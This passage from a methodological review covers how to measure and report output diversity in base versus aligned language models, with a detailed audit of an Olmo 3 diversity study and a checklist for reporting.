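Incoherence may explain part of the base model's lead. In a test on artificial sets of ten responses, the same scoring model gave 0.29 to a scrambled set and 0.19 to a coherent set with three kinds of response. The coherent set scored low because the scoring model had recognised all three kinds before the tenth response. Khoriaty and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve in such cases, because the variety would have been visible with fewer responses.

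### Dividing 10,000 generations

More prompts and more outputs per prompt reduce different errors. For their estimate of total entropy, Cheng and colleagues prove that the random error shrinks in proportion to

√(1/P + 1/(PK))

The cap on output length adds a separate error that more sampling does not remove. With 10,000 generations per model, PK is fixed, so the second term is 0.0001 however the experimenter divides them, and the sampling error depends only on the number of prompts. The last column shows the bias of plug-in entropy for a model with 100 equally likely answers per prompt. This bias depends only on K.

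| Prompts (P) | Outputs per prompt (K) | √(1/P + 1/(PK)) | Bias of plug-in entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.100 | −0.57 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.046 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.033 | −2.36 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.017 | −3.92 |

K, the number of outputs per prompt, does not bias mean pairwise distance or token entropy, so for these metrics it is better to sample many prompts with few outputs each. Counts of distinct answers and plug-in entropy need a large K, because adding prompts does not reduce their bias. Sampling ten times as many outputs for the same 100 prompts would require 90,000 more generations and reduce the first error by less than 0.5%.

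The formula gives equal weight to variation between prompts and variation between outputs for the same prompt. If the outputs vary much more than the prompts do, extra outputs per prompt help more than the table suggests. A small pilot study can measure both kinds of variation.

A study that needs both kinds of score can split its budget. With 10,000 generations, for example, it could sample 10 outputs for each of 800 prompts, which would give a precise average distance. It could use the remaining 2,000 generations to sample 100 outputs for each of 20 other prompts, enough to plot how the number of distinct answers grows with k. Twenty prompts would be too few for a precise average over prompts, but the plots would show whether ten outputs include nearly all of either model's answers.

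### Confidence intervals

Outputs for the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so 10,000 outputs from 100 prompts contain much less information than 10,000 independent observations. Suppose that entropy per token has a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts and 0.4 between outputs for the same prompt. With P = 100 and K = 100, the two standard errors are:

treating outputs as independent: √((0.3² + 0.4²)/10,000) = 0.005

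allowing for prompts: √(0.3²/100 + 0.4²/10,000) = 0.030

The first is six times too small, so it would make a difference of 0.02 look like a clear finding when that difference is well within the random error.

A bootstrap by prompt avoids this mistake without a formula. The experimenter draws P prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of both models' outputs for each one, and recalculates the diversity gap. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Keeping the two models' outputs together matters because a prompt that allows varied answers usually raises both scores, and much of that variation cancels in the difference.

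Cheng and colleagues resampled by prompt 2,000 times. The 29% rise in total entropy for Gemma's stories had a standard error of 8 percentage points, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 45%. Each model wrote 10,000 stories, but the interval is still wide because those stories answered only 100 prompts.

Resampling the outputs within a prompt as well can distort a diversity score, because drawing with replacement creates exact duplicates. With ten outputs per prompt (K = 10), these duplicates lower the mean pairwise distance by 10% on average and reduce the number of different answers. Pairs of outputs are not independent, since each output appears in nine of the 45 pairs.

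A bootstrap interval measures random error around the expected score but does not correct any bias from a small K. With a single pair of models, it reflects only uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A claim about alignment in general requires several pairs of base and aligned models, and the bootstrap should resample those pairs first.

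## Checking a published comparison step by step

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues is a good comparison to audit. It uses the same sampling settings for every model, removes reasoning before scoring, and includes checks on temperature, length and quality. It also publishes scores for each model on each task, so readers can test some of its conclusions.

### The main result

The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all from one base model. The Think models went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and went through the same three stages on different data. Six RL-Zero models were trained only with reinforcement learning. For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, with 500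 prompts for most tasks.

The mean embedding distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. Both final models scored below the base model on all 15 tasks. The RL-Zero models averaged 93% of the base model's distance.

That 93% combines results that vary widely between models and tasks. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models had only about half the base model's distance. On CRUXEval, where models predict the output of a program, one RL-Zero model had twice the base model's distance, which raised the task's average from 82% to 103%.

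### Temperature

Karouzos and colleagues also scored the base model at its recommended settings, T = 1 and top-p = 0.7, where its embedding distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Using shared settings therefore narrowed the measured gap. The Think model is 0.206 below the base model at the shared settings, but would be 0.251 below if the base model ran at its recommended ones.

This check does not isolate temperature, because top-p changed too, and the net effect depends on the shape of the distribution:

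| Next-token probabilities | Effective options at T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Effective options at T = 1, top-p 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| One token at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

In the real results, moving to the recommended settings raised the distance from 0.451 to 0.551 on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, but lowered it from 0.279 to 0.254 on CNN/DailyMail. The effect of temperature alone could therefore be larger than the average change suggests.

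The study did not sample the aligned models at any other temperature. In the four-option example from the section on temperature, the relative gap was smaller at T = 1 than at T = 0.6, so running both models at T = 1 might have narrowed the gap here too. It probably would not have closed it, because the Think model's distance would have to triple to reach 0.368, and the base model's distance rose by only 14% between the two settings.

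### Length

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that output length does not explain the diversity ranking. Their evidence is a table of length and embedding distance for each task, averaged over all 13 models. For example, answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average 137 words and have a distance of 0.128, while answers to TruthfulQA average 142 words and have a distance of 0.262. Across the 15 tasks, the correlation between length and distance is about 0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few tasks.

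This comparison shows that tasks with longer answers do not consistently have lower diversity. It cannot show whether the base and aligned models wrote texts of different lengths on the same task, because it averages length across models. With two models, the average would be 200 words if both wrote 200, but also if the base model wrote 100 and the aligned model 300. The published table would be identical in both cases, although length could affect the diversity gap only in the second.

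The study also treats summaries as a natural control because their length is limited. But outputs averaged 158 words on XSum, far more than a one-sentence summary, and 283 words on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. At least some of the models must have written much more than a short summary.

A table with one row for each model and task would supply the missing information if it listed the median output length, the share of outputs that reached the token limit, and the diversity score. Comparing diversity scores at each of several cutoff lengths, with all outputs cut to the same length, would then show whether the difference between models remains.

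Length alone is still unlikely to explain a fall of almost two thirds in embedding distance. The study used an mpnet encoder, and Liu and Shu found no consistent effect of length when they used one on Reddit comments. At its default setting, the encoder also ignores everything after the first 384 tokens, so text beyond that point doesn't affect the score. Those comments covered many subjects, however, so Liu and Shu's result may not hold for several answers to one prompt.

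### Why EAD rose while embedding distance fell

EAD on stories rises from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model. This could be because the wording became more varied after alignment, as Karouzos and colleagues argue, but it could also be because the base model's stories were repetitive or longer.

Length alone cannot explain a score of 0.23. The study averages EAD over sequences of one to five words. Ordinary prose rarely repeats sequences of four or five words, however long it is, so EAD for those sequences should be close to 1. The average would then be about 0.4 even if the other three scores were zero. The base model's outputs must therefore repeat many long phrases.

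Such phrases could recur inside one story or across several stories for the same prompt. The high embedding distance makes repetition inside one story more likely, at least in the part of each story that the encoder reads. That would also fit *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, which describes repetition as a known problem of low-temperature sampling. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, the repeated phrases in degenerate text averaged 186 characters, long enough to lower EAD for all five sequence lengths. Calculating EAD separately for each output would show how much of the repetition occurs inside single stories.

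The temperature check gives more direct evidence. The next table compares the base model at both settings with the final Think model at the shared settings.

| Task | Base EAD, T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 | Base EAD, T = 1 and top-p 0.7 | Think EAD | Embedding distance at shared settings, base → Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 |
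| WildBench (real user requests) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.34 → 0.17 |
| XSum | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 |
| GSM8K | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 |

On stories, the recommended settings raised the base model's EAD by about half but its embedding distance by only 9%. Less looping would have this effect, and would account for about a fifth of the EAD difference between the base and Think models, although the base model may still have looped at the recommended settings.

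EAD fell for both final models on five tasks (XSum, GSM8K, algebra and two sets of Python problems), although the study describes it as stable or rising after alignment. On all five, the base model's EAD differed by less than 10% between the two settings. On nine of the ten tasks where EAD rose, the base model scored at least 15% lower at the shared settings. So the apparent gain in vocabulary is mostly on tasks where the base model's score was most sensitive to sampling.

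A few endless loops probably do not explain the low score on stories. If normal stories had 500 tokens and an EAD of 0.80, and one base output in ten looped until the limit of 32,768 tokens, EAD would average about 0.25, close to the real score. But the base model's stories would then average more than 3,000 tokens. The RL-Zero models have similarly low EAD, between 0.29 and 0.40, so they would probably loop about as often. Together, these seven models would push the 13-model average well above the published 704 words, so most of the repetition is probably in shorter texts.

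Looping also depends on how long a model keeps writing. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) forced instruction-tuned models to write 16,000 tokens, and 41% of the outputs looped even when sampled from the untruncated distribution. The aligned Olmo models may have high EAD partly because they end their stories before they start to loop.

None of this explains the fall in embedding distance, and other evidence suggests that story content really narrows. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* compares stories by their emotional arc and type of opening, and finds less variety in both, even after training designed to preserve diversity.

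### Sample size

The main result uses mean pairwise distance, so K = 16 is not a problem for it. The Vendi score has a ceiling of 16, and the averages are far below that, at 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the final aligned models. Even the base model's stories, its most varied outputs, score 6.9.

A score well below 16 can still depend heavily on K. If every pair of stories were as far apart as the average pair, the Vendi scores would be:

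| Model | Average distance | Vendi score, K = 16 | Vendi score, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.54 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Think | 0.20 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The ratio between the models would rise from 2.9 to 4.9, so the published Vendi scores probably understate the difference. The base model's score of 6.9 also does not mean it can write only seven kinds of story.

Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the distance, so agreement between them is not independent evidence, but disagreement is informative. On Alpaca, the distance fell from 0.319 for the base model to 0.146 for the Think model, while the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. The base model's 16 outputs would score 4.1 if they were evenly spread at a distance of 0.319, so a score of 2.2 suggests that they form a few tight groups. HumanEval, one of the sets of Python problems, shows the same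 pattern, with a Vendi score of 2.5 where an even spread would give 5.5.

Some of these groups could consist of failed answers. Cheng and colleagues found that base models often returned empty replies to coding prompts, and a mix of empty and normal replies would produce this pattern. Counting empty and duplicate outputs would test this explanation.

### Errors removed and answers narrowed

The next table gives the distances Karouzos and colleagues used to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. The correct-only distances cover prompts with at least two correct outputs. IFEval tests whether models follow format instructions, and MBPP is the other set of Python problems.

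| Task | All outputs, base → Think | Correct outputs, base → Think | Narrowing as a share of the fall, Think | Same share, Instruct | Problems the base model solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% | 70% | 76% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% | 60% | 50% |
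| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% | 91% | 74% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% | 62% | 54% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.117 | 0.123 → 0.110 | 4% | 10% | 14% |

The shares in this table come from the published distances but differ from those stated in the paper, which are 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The largest discrepancy is for MBPP. Its stated 38% matches the share due to errors for the Instruct model, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. Measurements designed for code also indicate substantial narrowing on MBPP. Among correct programs, the distance measured with a code encoder fell from 0.310 to 0.130, and the structural difference fell from 0.927 to 0.590.

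The HumanEval result is unreliable because the base model's accuracy is 18% in the table of correct-only distances but 1.6% in the table of code quality. The second table shows that only 14% of problems had at least one correct program in 16 attempts. Average accuracy cannot exceed that share, so the two tables cannot describe the same outputs graded the same way. If the 14% is right, the base model's correct-only distance comes from at most 23 of 164 problems.

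The CRUXEval results show how much the choice of prompts can affect measured diversity. The final Instruct model's distance was 0.062 over all outputs but 0.139 over correct ones, although removing wrong answers should normally reduce variety. The distance probably rose because the second figure leaves out many prompts on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

The GSM8K comparison is the most reliable because the base model solved 95% of the problems at least once, so few prompts are excluded. Most of the fall in diversity on GSM8K remains when only correct answers are compared. Using only prompts where each model has at least two correct outputs would make the comparisons on the other tasks more reliable too.

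There is no such split for stories. A judge model picked the final aligned models' stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so the base model's stories may vary partly because they are bad in different ways.

### Which conclusions survive

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that changes at inference time alone cannot fix it. They report that making the Think models answer without reasoning did not recover diversity on any task or at any stage. In their table, however, distance rose on all three summarization tasks at all three stages. On TL;DR, the final Think model's distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The share of its summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the added variety may be poor writing. The broader claim about inference would require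 tests of other temperatures and sampling methods.

The effect of training data is also uncertain, because the Think and Instruct models differ in starting point as well as data. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model's distance was on average 62% below the base model's, while the Instruct model's was 38% below. But the Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the second round of fine-tuning restored some diversity.

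The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity partly because some of them changed little. On stories, judges preferred them to the base model only about half the time. An RL-Zero model trained for longer on code improved, solving 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Its distance over all outputs was 0.439, above the base model's. Its correct programs, however, had a distance of 0.071, below the Think model's 0.110. With the code encoder, the distances for the two models' correct programs were almost equal.

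| Published conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The final aligned models give more similar answers to the same prompt | Survives for Olmo 3 at T = 0.6; the exact size at equal length is unknown |
| The temperature difference does not explain the gap | Survives for the base model's settings; the aligned models need a sweep |
| Output length does not explain the gap | Plausible, but the length table does not test it |
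| Narrowing affects content while wording stays as varied or becomes more so | The part about content survives; EAD cannot support the part about wording |
| Narrowing among correct answers varies by task | Survives, but the exact shares do not, and HumanEval needs rechecking |
| Reinforcement learning alone preserves diversity | Survives as an average over all outputs; useful variety may still narrow |
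| Training data determines when diversity falls | Suggestive, because the two lines also have different starting points |
| Changes at inference time cannot restore diversity | Not established |

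## What a report of a diversity comparison should state

Published comparisons differ in nearly every setting that affects a diversity score. The table lists the settings used in eight of them. A setting marked with a dash may still appear in the paper's appendix or code.

| Study | T | Truncation | K | Prompts (P) | Treatment of length | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1 | — | 16 | 500 | EAD for the word-based score | — |
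| Wang and colleagues | 1 | Top-p 0.9 | 10 | — | EAD among 11 diversity scores | — |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | Top-p 0.9 | 50 | — | Entropy divided by output length, and by position | — |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95 | 16 | 164 to 817 per task | EAD; cap of 32,768 tokens | — |
| Liu | 1 | Top-p, value not stated | 10 | 200 or 790 | Cap of 40 tokens; longer caps on 50 questions | Bootstrap for some results |
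| Cheng and colleagues | 1 | Top-k 100 | 100 | 100 per task | Total entropy and entropy per token; cap of 4,000 tokens | Bootstrap by prompt |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.7 | — | 5 | 1,200 before matching | Pairs matched by length, then cut; cap of 100 tokens | — |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | 1 | — | 10 | 150 and 39 | Equal bytes for each prompt; cap of 100 tokens | — |

A report should name the truncation rule as well as its value, because the rule can affect measured diversity. Wang and colleagues repeated the set-up of the "Artificial Hivemind" study (2025), which measures how often a model repeats itself on open-ended requests. With top-p, 5% of an aligned Llama model's outputs fell in the least similar range, compared with 8% with min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one.

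### Which results can be compared

No two rows match in every column, so absolute scores are comparable only within a study.

The two most comparable studies are by Kirk and colleagues and by Karouzos and colleagues. Both use K = 16, about 500 prompts and the same three kinds of score, and both include summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. But they sample at different temperatures, and Kirk and colleagues start from a fine-tuned model instead of a base model. Readers can therefore compare the direction of change after supervised fine-tuning, but not its size.

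Wang et al. and Liu both count clusters among ten outputs at T = 1, and both find eight or nine for the base model and about three for the aligned one. Both studies find less diversity in the aligned model, but they group outputs by different rules, so their similar counts don't confirm each other.

Yang and colleagues' branching factors are not interchangeable with those of Cheng and colleagues. Yang and colleagues compute entropy after top-p has removed the unlikely tokens. For long outputs, they replace entropy with the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less compute.

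### The minimum list

Each item below guards against a known distortion.

| What to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version and numerical precision | Compressing a model's weights can change how alike its outputs are |
| Prompt format, chat template and whether reasoning was on | A chat format can lower diversity by itself |
| Stopping rule and token cap | A low cap can make answers look alike by keeping only their openings |
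| T, truncation rule and the order of the two | The order can decide which tokens remain |
| K and P | The same model gives more different answers in 50 draws than in 10 |
| Length distribution for each model, with the share of outputs at the cap | A mean of 295 tokens could describe ten ordinary outputs, or nine of 100 tokens and one loop of 2,048 |
| Score formula and direction, vocabulary size and encoder | Papers use one name for different calculations |
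| Pooling level | A score pooled over prompts does not measure per-prompt diversity |
| Intervals clustered by prompt | Outputs for one prompt are not independent evidence |
| A quality measure | Different ways of failing can count as diversity |
| Raw outputs | Other researchers can rescore them at another length, K or grouping rule |

Liu ran the tuned Mistral-7B on 30 questions with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. At one grouping threshold, all ten answers to a question fell into a single cluster on 63% of questions with 4-bit weights and 27% with 8-bit weights. At a stricter threshold, both figures were 7%. Liu concludes from the stricter threshold that precision does not matter, but the gap at the first threshold is a good reason to run the base and aligned models at the same precision and report it.

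A report should state how each score is calculated and whether a higher value means more diversity, because studies can use the same name for different scores. Wang and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both report "NLI diversity", which relies on a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. Wang and colleagues' formula averages the probability that one output implies another, so a lower score means more diversity. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, a higher score means more diversity, and a value above 1 means that the outputs contradict each other on balance.

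Their versions of EAD also differ. For sequences of n tokens, Wang and colleagues use the vocabulary size raised to the power n, while Karouzos and colleagues use the vocabulary size itself. With 48,000 token pairs and a vocabulary of 100,000, Karouzos and colleagues' version gives a score 26% higher for the same text.

The encoder can matter as much. On 50 questions, using the same similarity threshold, Liu found a single cluster for 78% of questions with one encoder and 92% with another. In a larger test, this share rose from 60% to 92% as the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90, although a stricter threshold should split clusters instead of merging them. Readers need the code and the outputs to resolve this kind of discrepancy.

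Intervals can change a conclusion. Liu reports that a top-p of 0.9 made the tuned Qwen model more repetitive, based on a rise in the share of single-cluster questions from 28.5% to 33.5%. The 95% interval for the 33.5% figure runs from 27% to 40%, which includes 28.5%. Because both settings used the same 200 questions, the appropriate test is an interval for the difference between the two shares, computed by resampling the questions.

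### Additional results for claims about cause

A paper that says alignment caused a gap, and not only that two systems differ, needs three more results.

1. **A temperature sweep for both models.** Liu tested the tuned Qwen model from T = 0.3 to T = 1.5, and the share of single-cluster questions fell from 62% to 38%. That shows how one model responds to temperature. Only the same sweep on the base model would show how the gap responds.
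2. **A length-matched result beside the unmatched one.** The paper should name the matching method and the share of each model's outputs that it kept.
3. **A curve over k.** This shows whether the base model's count of different answers is still climbing at k = K.

A claim about alignment in general also needs results from several pairs of base and aligned models, because the share of questions whose responses all fell into one cluster in Liu's study ranged from 0.5% for a Tulu model to 28.5% for Qwen.

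### What each item costs

Suppose a study samples ten outputs per prompt from each of two models, using 200 prompts, for 4,000 outputs in all. The next table lists the items in order of the effort they require, from least to most.

| Item | Additional outputs |
|---|---|
| Write down the settings, formulas and pooling level | 0 |
| Compute length distributions, intervals, truncated scores and a curve up to k = 10 | 0 |
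| Release the outputs (about 5 megabytes at 300 tokens each) | 0 |
| Score quality | 0, but up to 4,000 judgements |
| Extend the curve to k = 100 on 20 of the prompts | 3,600 |
| Repeat the study at two assigned lengths | 8,000 |
| Repeat the study at four more temperatures | 16,000 |

Someone with a small budget should do everything in the first three rows. For quality, judging one output per prompt from each model takes 400 judgements and still covers every prompt. Running the sweep on 50 prompts reduces it to 4,000 outputs but makes the intervals about twice as wide. Truncation gives a partial length-matched result without generating more outputs.

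### Scoring tools and proposals

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* comes with a free Python package, "diversity", that computes compression ratios, self-BLEU, n-gram diversity, self-repetition and several embedding-based scores for a list of texts. One function runs all the metrics and prints a table. A companion website highlights repeated phrases and grammatical patterns, which helps find stock openings that are not visible in a single score.

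The study recommends reporting four scores: the compression ratio of the text, the compression ratio of its parts of speech, self-repetition and self-BLEU. It says text length must accompany them.

The package standardises only the diversity calculation. It was built for one output per input, so a user who wants per-prompt diversity has to call it separately for each prompt and average the results. The user also has to record the sampling settings, measure quality and compute intervals by prompt.

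The package's published description defines the compression ratio as compressed size over original size in the text, but as the reverse in the equation. Its equation for average similarity divides the sum over all pairs by the number of texts minus one. For 500 texts, that would give hundreds of times the average, yet the published scores are all below 1. A paper that uses the package should therefore give the package's version number and state whether higher or lower scores mean more diversity.

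*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate definition of what counts as a difference for each of eight categories of request. Two solutions to a mathematics problem differ if they use different strategies, while two stories differ if they vary in elements such as plot or genre. For a question with one correct answer, the responses should not vary.

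Eleven people labelled each of 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or meaningfully different. The table shows how well each score matched the majority label.

| Score | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Judge models given the category's definition | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

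The judges did best overall, but two of the three did worse than embedding distance on creative writing, where diversity matters most. Each category had only 15 pairs, so these differences are uncertain. Compression did badly, perhaps because two responses give gzip little text to compress. The study included no base model, so it does not show how the judges would treat looping or off-topic text. Jain and colleagues also leave the choice of length, K and intervals to the experimenter.

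Wang and colleagues propose summarizing a whole sweep with a Coverage score, the area under a curve of diversity against quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set zero quality at the base model's level at T = 1 and zero diversity at the aligned model's level at T = 1, and discard any point outside this range. The score suits their aim of comparing methods that combine the two models, but it is a poor way to compare the models with each other because it discards every base-model setting with lower quality than at T = 1, however varied the outputs are.

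### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph covers the minimum list and the three additional results. The models and all the numbers are invented.

> Heron-8B (base) and Heron-8B-Chat (aligned), both with 16-bit weights, wrote ten stories for each of 200 prompts at T = 1, without top-p or top-k. The base model received the opening of a story. The aligned model received an instruction with the same opening, in its chat template and with reasoning off. Scoring excluded the opening. Generation stopped at the end marker or at 2,000 tokens, and 4% of base outputs and 0.5% of aligned outputs reached that cap. Median length was 210 tokens for the base model (middle half 90 to 430) and 480 for the aligned model (400 to 560). Mean pairwise cosine distance, computed for each prompt with all-mpnet-base-v2 on the first 384 tokens and then averaged over prompts, was 0.52 for the base model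 and 0.31 for the aligned model, which is 0.21 lower (95% interval 0.19 to 0.23, from 2,000 bootstrap samples of prompts). When outputs under 100 tokens were dropped and the rest cut to 100, the aligned model's distance was 0.24 lower (0.21 to 0.27). This kept 73% of base outputs and 99% of aligned ones. With full outputs, it was 0.18 lower at T = 0.7 and 0.20 lower at T = 1.2. Human raters who did not know which model wrote each story accepted 41% of the base model's stories and 88% of the aligned model's. Ten stories included, on average, 8.9 kinds for the base model and 4.2 for the aligned model, of which 3.8 and 3.9 were acceptable. The tenth story raised the total number of kinds by 0.8 for the base model and 0.2 for the aligned model, so ten stories understate the base model's range more. The supplementary files contain all outputs, ratings, prompts and scoring code.
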